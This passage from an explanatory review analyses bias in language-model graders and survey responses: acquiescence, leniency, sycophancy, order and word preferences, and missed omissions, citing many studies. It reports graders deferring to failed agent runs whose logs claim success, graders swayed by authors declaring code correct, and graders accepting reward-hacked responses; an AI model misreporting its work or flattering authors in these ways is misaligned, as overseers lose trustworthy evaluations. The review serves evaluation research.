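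The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for met and unmet criteria, which can't be checked with a single pair of rates. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found this assumption false for three language models answering trivia questions. The evidence was the probability each model gave its answer, and it varied less for wrong answers than for correct ones, with a spread 0.52 to 0.84 times as large.

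If a grader's evidence behaved like this, with a ratio of 0.6, its d' could fall from 1.6 to 0.9 as a lower threshold raised the share of unmet criteria it accepted from 16% to 75%. A very lenient grader may therefore discriminate somewhat better than its d' suggests. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no helps because researchers can then try several thresholds on the same answers.

### Splitting the threshold

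A c of −1.2 on positive criteria can come from acquiescence, leniency or both. With gold labels and both wordings, we can separate them in the same way that balanced keying separates yea-saying from a trait. For the reversed wording, H is the share of faulty responses for which the grader says yes to "contains a factual error", and F is the share of flawless responses for which it says yes. Then:

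> lean towards "yes" = (c on positive wording + c on reversed wording) / 2
>
> lean towards passing the work = (c on positive wording − c on reversed wording) / 2

More negative values again mean a stronger lean. If c is −1.2 on the positive wording and −0.8 on the reversed one, the lean towards "yes" is −1.0 and the lean towards passing the work is −0.2, so the grader is mainly acquiescent. If c on the reversed wording is +0.8 instead, the lean towards "yes" is −0.2 and the lean towards passing the work is −1.0, so the grader is mainly lenient. The calculation assumes that the grader finds errors equally well under both wordings. Comparing the two values of d' tests this assumption.

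Dong and colleagues made a similar split by asking whether using a tool was wise and also whether it was unwise or a mistake. Four of the 16 models they tested seemed reluctant to recommend tools, but they also mostly said no to the reversed questions, so their apparent reluctance was a preference for "no". The other twelve were still reluctant after the correction for this preference.

### Other reasons for saying yes

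Several other habits also produce too many passes, and changing one thing at a time can separate them:

| Possible cause | What to change | What happens if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The grader assumes that most work is good | State the true share of failing work | The excess passes disappear |
| It misses omissions | Compare missing content with wrong content | It passes mainly the work with missing content |
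| It defers to a confident author | Remove the author's claims, or replace them with doubts | It passes less of the same work |
| It favors the first option | Swap the order of the options | Its verdicts change with the order |
| It favors the word "yes" | Use other answer words, or let "yes" mean "fails" | The lean disappears or reverses |

**Assuming that most work is good.** This can be sensible. If wrong passes and wrong rejections count equally, the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts is:

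> best c = ln(share unmet / share met) / d'

About 7.5% of the feedback in Jain and colleagues' study was invalid, so the most accurate c for a d' of 1.1 is about −2.3. A grader with that threshold would accept 96% of the invalid feedback and still be right slightly more often than the typical grader in the study. Knowing how much of the feedback was valid could therefore explain all of the typical grader's readiness to say yes, although nothing shows that it does. The same explanation doesn't work for Zhu's grader, because about 55% of the points were present in that test, which puts the most accurate c at −0.05, far from the grader's c of −0.9.

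Language models do respond to information about the mix, but often by too little or too much. When the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that a text is AI-written rise by a factor of 16. Laubrock found that before the training that turns them into assistants, models shifted their answers by much less than this. After it, five of six shifted by more, up to 3.9 times as much on a logarithmic scale. The test in the table therefore uses the true share and looks for any excess that remains. A lenient grader might also pass less work after a warning about failures.

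Worked examples in a prompt can also imply a mix of verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of examples with the verdict "yes". The grader accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than human raters did when most examples were positive, but stayed within 1.5 points of them when most were negative. A grader that learned the mix from its examples should have become stricter with mostly negative examples as well as more lenient with mostly positive ones, so something else must be involved, though only one of the sets of examples leaned towards "yes".

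In Zhu's test, the grader missed an omission but caught an error in the same answer, which explained how a refrigerator works. The answer said that expansion cools the refrigerant but never mentioned an expansion valve, and the grader credited it with the valve anyway. The answer also wrongly claimed that evaporation releases heat into the interior, and the grader correctly gave no credit for the point this claim replaced.

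In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared how well graders detect omissions and added or altered statements in clinical notes. They paired each flawless note with a copy containing one error and counted how often a grader gave the flawed copy the worse score, with ties counting as half. Across eight grader designs, the figure was 79–94% for added or altered statements but 50–63% for omissions, where 50% is chance. General leniency would not produce this gap, because a lenient grader should forgive both kinds of error.

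When Fox and colleagues told a yes/no grader to check notes for completeness as well as accuracy, it flagged more notes but barely improved at distinguishing those with omissions from flawless ones. It flagged 40% of the notes with omissions, up from 10%, but also 32% of the flawless notes, up from 9%. With an unflagged note counted as a pass, c rose from about −1.3 to −0.4, while d' rose only from 0.04 to 0.2.

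Sycophancy is a tendency to go along with what a person says or seems to want, such as when a grader defers to an author who insists that the work is correct. It differs from acquiescence, in which the grader agrees with the criterion. *FramingQA* (2026) similarly distinguishes social pressure from a false assumption built into a question, which can mislead a model even without such pressure.

A sycophantic grader will usually give consistent answers to reversed criteria, because the author's claim that the work is correct supports "free of errors" and contradicts "contains an error". The test for sycophancy is to change the claim but not the work. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) did this with computer programs. Among the changes that made graders more favorable, declaring the code correct had the largest effect. Cues that undermined the author's authority made graders harsher in 95%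 of the comparisons. Acquiescence wouldn't explain either result, because the question to the grader stayed the same.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise treats authority, assertive wording, sycophancy and position as separate biases. It covers twelve biases in total and finds that even strong graders are susceptible to several of them.

**Favoring an option or a word.** A model's answer can depend heavily on the order of the options. One of Laubrock's models called 89% of the short chat messages AI-written with the options in one order and none with the order reversed. Order also affects graders that choose the better of two responses. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the responses changed 32% of the weakest grader's verdicts and up to 14.7% of those from the strongest family of models.

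The graders in Jain and colleagues' study chose between "valid" and "invalid", so a preference for the word "yes" can't explain their lean toward "valid". But the prompt listed "valid" first, and its worked example began with feedback marked "valid", either of which could have contributed.

A preference for the word "yes" is the hardest of these habits to tell from acquiescence, because both produce "yes" to a statement and its opposite. Questions where "no" expresses agreement can distinguish them, because an acquiescent grader would answer "no" while a grader that prefers the word "yes" would still answer "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used such questions and found a preference for the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

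## Agreement bias in language models answering surveys and yes/no questions

Researchers have given language models personality questionnaires, opinion polls, moral dilemmas, logic questions and legal texts, partly to find out whether the models share people's bias towards agreeing. Many models favour one answer regardless of the question, but that answer is often "no" or "disagree".

### Early findings

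Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and compared their answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. They measured "agree bias" as the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average recoded score on reverse-keyed items. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and one who ticks "strongly agree" for every item scores 5 − 1 = 4.

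People's agree bias averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models scored about 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people, and fewer than one person in 200 scored as high as the other two models. Agree bias is twice the acquiescence index from balanced keying, so yea-saying shifted each answer by about 0.3 points for GPT-4 and about 0.75 points for the other two.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found no such pattern in nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. They made 176 pairs, each consisting of a survey question and a version reworded to invite agreement. For example, a question about whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became a yes/no question starting "Wouldn't you agree". A model biased toward agreement should answer "yes" to the reworded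 question more often than it picks "more united" in the original.

No model in the study behaved like people across all five survey effects tested, including acquiescence. Typos also changed the models' answers, although they don't change people's, so a shift after rewording may not be due to a tendency to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* points out that the study's rewording was also ambiguous, because it is not always clear whether "no" to "Wouldn't you agree...?" expresses agreement or disagreement.

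### The personality profiles of 56 models

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 46 models that anyone can download and 10 proprietary ones. Each model answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with every item in a fresh conversation so that the model couldn't see its earlier answers. The human comparison group had 20,993 people.

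The main test starts from the equations for balanced keying, in which the trait moves the forward and reversed averages in opposite directions and δ moves them together. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward average have a low reversed average, and the two correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in δ, the correlation is positive. In this model the correlation gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from response bias:

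> share from response bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism, scores on items such as "I worry about things" and reversed items such as "I keep my cool" had a correlation of −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Response bias therefore accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across all five traits, it accounts for 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

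Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items, but excluding them only lowers the range for models to 78–87%. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either. Many reversed items, like "I keep my cool", contain no negation, and when Meyer and colleagues used only those, the correlations changed by at most 0.08.

These percentages don't measure how large the bias is, because they also depend on how much the trait varies. Suppose δ has a standard deviation of 0.2 points among both people and models, while the trait has a standard deviation of 0.6 among people and 0.1 among models. Bias would then account for 10% of the differences between people and 80% of those between models, although both groups are equally biased. Something like this partly explains the actual percentages, since the models clustered near the middle of each trait.

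But most models were also more biased than people. Meyer and colleagues compared each respondent's profile from forward-keyed items with the profile from reversed items, using the personality questionnaire and several measures of risk-taking. On their summary bias measure, the average person scored 0.09, proprietary models averaged 0.23, and downloadable ones averaged 0.48. The least biased model scored 0.15 and the most biased 0.99. Among downloadable models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the relationship between size and bias was not statistically significant for any trait.

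The bias also makes questionnaires look reliable when they aren't. Among 29 personality and risk measures, those with almost no reversed items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96 for the models. Alpha is a standard index of how consistent the answers to a measure's items are, and psychologists normally consider such values good. On balanced measures, the average correlation between items was close to zero for the models, while people's answers remained consistent, as they should if the items measure a real trait.

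Meyer and colleagues doubt that the bias is acquiescence, because some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. This is good evidence against a general tendency of language models to agree, but weaker evidence against acquiescence as a trait of particular models, since people also include both yeasayers and naysayers. Each model's bias was stable across similar questionnaires and less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks, which also resembles the human pattern. However, a model that prefers the number 4 looks just like one that tends to agree, and the keying of the items can't separate the two.

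### Models answering in place of employees

Some researchers use language models in place of survey participants. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items about their work. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and job, and answered as each of them in turn.

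Two of the questionnaires had both forward-keyed and reversed items, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could calculate a balanced index of agreement. They report how far each model's average lies from the human average, in standard deviations of the human index. A score of zero therefore means that a model is as acquiescent as the average employee in the sample, not that it has no acquiescence bias.

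| Model | Agreement compared with people (SD) |
|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | +1.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.54 |

The average across the 37 models was +0.24, and 29 were above zero. All six Claude models were below zero and all five OpenAI models were above it, so the developer's training may matter. The models differed from people more in using less of the scale. A model's answers for one employee had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's answers.

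Keying also affects the direction of the result. Across all 68 items, most of them forward-keyed, the models' answers averaged about half a point lower than people's. Someone who looked only at that average would have concluded that the models were biased toward disagreeing.

In a test with six models, an instruction to answer like a real, varied person and avoid excessive agreement raised the index from +0.21 to +0.33 instead of lowering it. The same instruction included a request to use the extremes of the scale, which could have exaggerated an existing lean. Showing the models three real employees' answers lowered the index only slightly, from +0.21 to +0.18.

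This study need not contradict the one with 56 models, because the two made different comparisons. In a separate test with repeated answers, forward-keyed and reversed items correlated negatively for all 31 models, with an average correlation of −0.52. Those correlations are across the employees that one model imitated, and the profiles gave the model a reason to vary the trait. Meyer and colleagues compared models that had no profile to imitate. A model can distinguish an enthusiastic employee from a reluctant one and still add the same δ to both.

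### Legal texts and the word "no"

Classifying a text is closer to grading than describing a personality is, because the answer can be wrong. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models on nine legal text classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. A typical task was to decide whether a contract clause was valid or void. The neutral wording of the question offered both options. The other wordings asked "Is this clause valid?" or began with "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" or "Do you disagree".

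In English, models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question 31% to 203% more often than they picked the second option, such as "void", under the neutral wording. The paper also reports that all but one model answered "no" more often when asked "Do you disagree". Its conclusion that models prefer the word "no" rests mainly on these results. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The result for "Do you disagree" depends on a mismatched comparison. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means saying the clause is valid, which is the first option, but the paper compares the number of "no" answers with how often the models had picked the second option. All five models answered "no" less often than they had picked the first option under the neutral wording. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had picked the first option 2,915 times but answered "no" only 1,390 times.

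The English results show a shift towards the second option under the plain, "agree" and "disagree" wordings, whether choosing it meant answering "no" or "yes". The neutral prompt always listed the same option first, which may have inflated that option's count and made every other wording look more negative.

We can avoid the neutral wording altogether by adding up the rates of "yes" to the "agree" and "disagree" questions, which should come to 100% for a consistent model. The paper's English counts, which cover 3,394 texts per wording, give these figures (the totals come from unrounded rates):

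| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

On this comparison, four of the five models leaned towards "yes", and each of them gave contradictory "yes" answers about at least a fifth of the texts. In Polish, the five totals ranged from 107% to 162%. In German, they ranged from 85% to 134%, and only two were above 100%.

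A model that misread "disagree" as "agree" would also give contradictory answers. This could explain the totals for Llama 3.1 and Gemma in English, because both agreed with most of the statements. It can't explain the totals for Mistral and Llama 3.3, because they agreed with fewer than half, and misreading would have pushed their totals below 100%. But every yes/no prompt named "Yes" before "No", so a preference for the first word could still look like yea-saying.

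The experiment also used only legal texts, one prompt per wording, and models from 2024 and early 2025. It is therefore better evidence that wording affects classification than that models generally prefer either word.

### Logic questions

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions with known answers. One prompt says that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether it is true that Savir might be there. The correct answer is yes, or no if the question asks whether it is false. The 14,320 prompts varied in form of inference, wording, names and activities.

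Their main measure is the "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. A model that always says yes scores 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second, so its floor is 0. For a grader, the floor would be the lower of the true-positive and true-negative rates.

Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above chance. Not knowing the answers can't by itself explain such low floors, since tossing a coin would get about half of each kind of question right. Hasan and colleagues found that most models systematically favored one answer, "yes" for some and "no" for others.

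Replacing a negative adjective in a question with "not", such as changing "incorrect" to "not correct", changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points, even though the meaning stayed the same. Part of the difference may arise because a question starting "Is it not..." can sound as if the speaker expects a yes.

### The word, its position and the verdict

A model may answer "yes" because it favors the word "yes", the position of that word in the prompt, or whatever the question proposes. The last is closest to human acquiescence. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these three biases by giving ten models many equivalent versions of 20 moral dilemmas.

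In some versions of the question, Huang asked whether the model approved of an action, and in others whether it opposed the action, with "yes" printed first or second. Comparing these versions separates a bias toward the word "yes" from a bias toward its position. It can't separate a bias toward the word from a bias toward agreement, because answering "yes" always means agreeing with what the question proposes. Huang therefore also used neutral labels, such as A and B, and varied which label meant agreement. If a model still agrees too often with both "I approve" and "I oppose", it is biased toward agreement itself.

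The results are on a scale from −1 to +1. In the first three columns of numbers, a negative value means a lean towards "no" when "yes" comes first, and in the last column a positive value means a lean towards accepting the proposal. All three models answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Overall lean | From the word | From its position | Towards accepting, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
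| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

For Sonnet 4.5, the −0.91 means that the rates of "yes" to approving and to opposing added up to about 9%. It appears strongly biased toward "no" in the yes/no format, but this bias disappears with neutral labels. Luna has the opposite profile. It looks almost unbiased with yes/no answers, but its +0.42 means that it would accept the proposal 71% of the time if it had no preference between the two actions.

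One possible explanation is that Luna is biased toward both accepting the proposal and the word "no", and that these biases roughly cancel in a yes/no question. If so, someone who uses only yes/no answers may not have a problem, but the bias toward accepting could appear if they changed the labels, for example to "pass" and "fail".

Asking models to reason before answering reduced some of these leans. Sonnet 4.5's overall lean moved 0.70 towards zero, and Luna's lean towards accepting fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at the highest of three reasoning settings. In other models, one component of the lean shrank while another remained.

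The leans affected answers most in dilemmas where a model had no clear preference. When a model strongly favored one action, it usually answered consistently under both wordings. Cronbach had found much the same in people. If this holds for graders, they would give more contradictory answers on borderline criteria than on clear ones.

Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify them. The decisions agreed well with separate ratings of how acceptable each action was (median correlation 0.87). The models therefore had fairly stable preferences about the dilemmas, and much of the inconsistency came from the answer format.

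### Whether the findings conflict

The studies conflict on whether language models in general tend to agree. Sühr's three models did, and the average model imitating Lithuanian employees did slightly. But some of the 56 models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, as did the models answering logic questions. There is much better evidence that individual models have their own leanings. In humans, the average shift towards agreement is well established, but the evidence for stable differences between people is weaker.

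A model's tendency to agree can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest agreement index of the 37 models in the employee survey, but in Huang's moral dilemmas it leaned towards accepting the proposal by about +0.3. This isn't strictly a reversal, because the two scales differ and the survey index is relative to people who may themselves be biased towards agreeing. Still, the survey result alone would have been a poor predictor of the model's answers to the dilemmas.

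A more basic reason not to apply the questionnaire results to graders is that describing oneself and judging a text are different tasks. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models to rate themselves on habits such as refusing too much or adding needless disclaimers. People then rated samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the self-ratings and the human ratings was only 0.09. But when three language models judged the same kinds of samples, their ratings correlated with people's at 0.51. Language models can apparently rate text moderately well even if they describe themselves poorly.

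Contreras didn't test whether a tendency to answer "agree" carries over from one task to the other. Meyer and colleagues found that it carries over only partly between questionnaires and choice tasks, and a rubric criterion is even less like a question about one's own personality. The legal and logic questions are the better guide to grading, because they require a yes/no verdict on a given text and have correct answers.

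Answering yes/no questions about contract clauses or logic puzzles differs from grading because the model isn't judging someone's attempt at a task, so there is no author to be generous to. In Jain and colleagues' study of models grading programming feedback, even the strictest grader was lenient. If readiness to say yes fully explained this leniency, and models could lean toward either yes or no, as they do on logic questions, some of those graders should have been too harsh.

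## How lenient language-model graders are

Published error rates for LLM graders vary widely. In one study, typical graders missed three-quarters of the faults. In another, all but one of the LLM graders gave essays lower marks than people did, by up to a fifth of the scale. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, but the same model can also be lenient on one task and harsh on another.

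### Graders that accept too much

Some of the lowest true-negative rates come from Jain and colleagues. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and then judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid items but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

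The experts used "valid" broadly. About 900 of the 5,520 valid items were suggestions for better style or unnecessary explanations of the code. Of the 453 invalid items, 362 were incorrect suggestions and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the program. To reject an incorrect suggestion, a grader has to work out what the student's program does, so graders may have wrongly accepted many items because they failed to find the fault.

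On average, the graders overestimated how much of the feedback was valid. The largest error by a single grader, however, was an underestimate. That grader accepted only 75.2% of the feedback from one model, while the experts accepted 92.8%. This can happen when so few items are invalid.

Zhu constructed the answers to be graded, which avoided disputes about gold labels. Each of 15 science questions had a checklist of ten points, and each answer included a random selection of them. Zhu usually replaced an absent point with a sentence on the same subtopic that didn't make the point, and otherwise put nothing in its place. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 of the 210 answers. It accepted 10.4% of absent points (95% interval 5.5–15.5%) and rejected almost no present ones, so the average answer scored about half a point too high out of ten.

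The 10.4% partly reflects how hard Zhu made the test. On an earlier, easier version, models from the same family made almost no errors, too few to study. On the harder version, 5 of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. A grader that said yes regardless of content would have spread its errors more evenly.

The broadest test concerns computer-using agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking and typing. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 recorded runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run as a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 57% of the runs were failures. The team then asked 27 models to judge the runs from a text log of the agent's reasoning and actions and the last five screenshots.

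On average, the graders accepted 93% of the successful runs and caught 77% of the failed ones. Of the 27 graders, 23 did better on successes than on failures. Here are six of them, with results for all runs and for a subset of 284 hard ones:

| Grader | True-positive rate, all runs | True-negative rate, all runs | True-positive rate, hard runs | True-negative rate, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
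| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 62.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

The human annotators had disagreed on most of the hard runs, and many of the failures among them looked like completed tasks. The hard runs show how graders handle deceptive cases, but the error rates on them aren't typical. On these runs, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly everything, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected more than half of the real successes.

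Sun and colleagues also sorted the wrong verdicts by type and found that two-thirds were acceptances of incomplete tasks. They say this was the most common error for every grader, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. That can't be true of all 27 graders, because by the paper's accuracy figures, wrong acceptances of any kind made up about 47% of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors and only 28% of the strictest grader's. The claim may hold for the seven graders whose errors they show in detail.

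The graders seem to have relied heavily on the agent's account. Removing the text log changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changes to the screenshots affected only 5–7%. Failed runs often end with the agent claiming success, and Sun and colleagues suspect that these claims mislead the graders. This would be deference to a confident author rather than acquiescence. But the log also contains evidence of what the agent did. Removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its actions changed only 11.6% of the verdicts, so the agent's claims can't account for the whole effect.

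### Which faults get through

Accepting incomplete work is also common when graders check written answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the wrong acceptances in their experiments on reward hacking:

- In 36.0%, the response met only part of a requirement with several parts.
- In 34.6%, the response only implied something that the criterion required it to state.
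- In 29.4%, the response contained something related to the requirement but different from it.

The first two types, about 70% of the total, involve something missing. The proportions were about the same for weak and strong graders.

These figures, like those for unfinished computer tasks, are shares of errors. They don't show that graders miss omissions more often than other faults, because omissions may be the most common fault in the work. Fox and colleagues' comparison of clinical notes is better evidence that graders miss omissions more often, since its graders detected added or altered statements fairly well but omissions barely better than chance.

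Yet graders can be very lenient when nothing is missing. All the invalid feedback in Jain and colleagues' study contained an error, and the typical grader still accepted at least three-quarters of it. Graders may miss both kinds of fault because reading the text isn't enough to reveal them. To notice an omission, a grader has to compare the text with everything it should contain, and to notice bad programming advice, it has to compare the advice with what the program does.

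Graders can also be stricter than people about omissions. In *Beyond Case Law*, wrong rejections far outnumbered wrong acceptances. The grader sometimes rejected legal answers that were consistent with the facts but left out detail, while people accepted such answers.

A grader may also notice an error and still score the work too high. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests graders on real students' solutions to mathematics problems, describes cases in which a grader gave too many marks to work with plausible reasoning or a correct final answer. In two of these cases, the grader had identified the student's key error. Those two cases show leniency in the ordinary sense, because being better at finding errors wouldn't have helped. They are illustrations, though, and don't establish how often this happens.

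Peng and colleagues read through the mistakes of the best graders in their study and found both lenient and overly strict judgments. Some graders accepted partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion, while others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording or an explanation.

### Graders that are harsher than people

Essay scoring provides the strongest evidence against the idea that language models are generally lenient graders. In a pre-registered study by Sunkavalli, 12 models from four companies each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on the 0–1000 scale of the national school-leaving exam. Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays an average of 30 points above the human reference. The other 11 models were harsher, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below the human reference.

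The models' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.53) and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite (0.50) had similar correlations, but Sonnet scored the same essays 166 points lower on average. Someone who chose a grader by its correlation would have learned almost nothing about how severely it graded.

The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no information about who marked them. If those sites are generous, an accurate grader would look harsh. Sunkavalli's second set of essays is better in this respect because two trained raters scored each of its 1,400 English essays. One model had become unavailable, but the other 11 were all harsher than the human raters on each of the four essay tasks. Averaged over the tasks, their scores were lower by 12% to 31% of the scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest.

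Differences this large would change who passes. On one of the English tasks, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the median grader failed essays that one of the human raters had passed, and these made up 66% of all essays. The corresponding figure for the other human rater was 4%.

A grader that is harsh on average may still be relatively lenient towards weak essays on some tasks. On the Brazilian essays, the models gave the weakest fifth about 62 points more than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Some of this is a statistical artifact, since the essays with the lowest human scores include some that people scored too low by mistake. Sunkavalli checked this on the English essays by sorting them by one rater's scores and comparing the models with the other rater. The pattern remained on two tasks, disappeared on one and reversed on another.

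*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM graders also scored essays lower than people did and penalized minor errors that people discounted. The scoring format could also explain part of the gap between model and human scores. A grader may identify an essay as mediocre but be unable to predict whether people would give it 500 points or 650, whereas a yes/no criterion depends less on convention.

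Other graders give average scores very close to people's. The main grader in *BenGER*, the German law benchmark, averaged only 0.01 raw points out of 100 below the human reviewers. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored statistical reports slightly lower than people did overall (by 0.05), even though it had written them itself, and much lower on how well they discussed the limitations of the data (0.75 compared with 0.94). Close averages don't show that graders and people agree on each piece of work, because generous and harsh verdicts can cancel out.

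### When "yes" is bad for the author

A test in which "yes" is unfavorable can help separate acquiescence from generosity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had language models rate social media comments with a ten-item hate-speech questionnaire, with items such as whether a comment insults a group, dehumanizes it or calls for violence against it. Earlier, 11,143 people had used the questionnaire to rate about 50,000 comments.

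Sachdeva and Boudol used a many-facet Rasch model to estimate where each language model stood relative to the human raters. They fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the items at the values estimated from the human ratings. All nine models in the main comparison marked comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater.

Generosity towards the people who wrote the comments would have produced the opposite result. Yea-saying (a tendency to agree regardless of content) and strictness about hateful language would both produce this one, but the results for individual items suggest that yea-saying isn't the main cause. Yea-saying should affect all the items about equally. Yet relative to their own overall tendency, all nine models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech. They were generally less ready to endorse the items on dehumanization, violence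 and genocide, apparently because they read these more literally. Some items also use a scale between two opposites, such as attacking or defending a group, so a tendency to agree should have less effect on them.

Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant to mark comments as hateful (the correlation between capability and reluctance was 0.52). Putting the most severe items first in the prompt also made the four least capable of the nine models more reluctant, reducing their odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

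Negative criteria in a rubric offer a similar test. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) compared five LLM graders with native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic on 302 responses, using rubrics that put most of their weight on negative criteria. Four graders scored the responses 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the native speakers did, and GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points lower.

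Yea-saying is a poor explanation for the high scores, because agreeing with a negative criterion lowers the score. But the study's design favors a finding of leniency. The native speakers wrote each negative criterion about an error they had already seen in the response, so the correct verdict was always "error present", and the only mistake a grader could make on these criteria was to be too lenient. The study therefore shows that graders overlook or excuse errors, but not how often they would report errors that aren't there.

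### What changes when the prompt changes

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 grader setups, combining ten models, three prompts of different lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each setup judged 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%.

Leniency here is the share of a grader's errors that are wrong acceptances, not the share of wrong answers it accepts. It was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. At 96.5% accuracy, a grader makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, so the longest prompt reduced wrong acceptances from roughly 17 to 11, while wrong rejections rose from about 4 to 10. The prompt clearly affected the direction of the errors, but each kind of error changed by only about one answer in a hundred.

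Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, found a similar shift on a different task. Adding written guidance about the conventions of investment banking made their grader mark criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. The grader correctly identified more unmet criteria but wrongly marked more met ones as unmet, with no clear change in overall performance.

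In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the choice of model had a larger effect than the prompt. The models differed most on 124 answers where at least 90% of the setups, but not all, agreed. On these answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b erred only by rejecting correct ones.

The range from 0% to 100% is less dramatic than it sounds, because at most six of the 60 setups could be wrong on any one of these answers, so the average setup made at most 12 errors on them. Gemini 3.7 Flash may also have favored these answers because another Gemini model wrote all of them.

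A more basic limitation of this study is that its gold labels would not reveal leniency shared by nearly all the models, just as agreement among a panel of essay raters would not reveal leniency they share. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the setups agreed on it, and people decided only the other 47 cases. If nearly all the models wrongly accepted an answer, the few that rejected it would count as too strict.

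### One model on different tasks

Several models appear in more than one study, so we can check whether a model that is lenient on one task is also lenient on others. Some of the figures below come from Dücker and colleagues, who tested graders on two kinds of work by AI agents. The first was 24 investment-banking tasks, with 2,464 criteria that bankers had labelled. The second was personal-productivity tasks, such as sending messages and managing a calendar. The error rates for these tasks are approximate because they are calculated from the team's published overall scores.

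| Model | Task | True-positive rate | True-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
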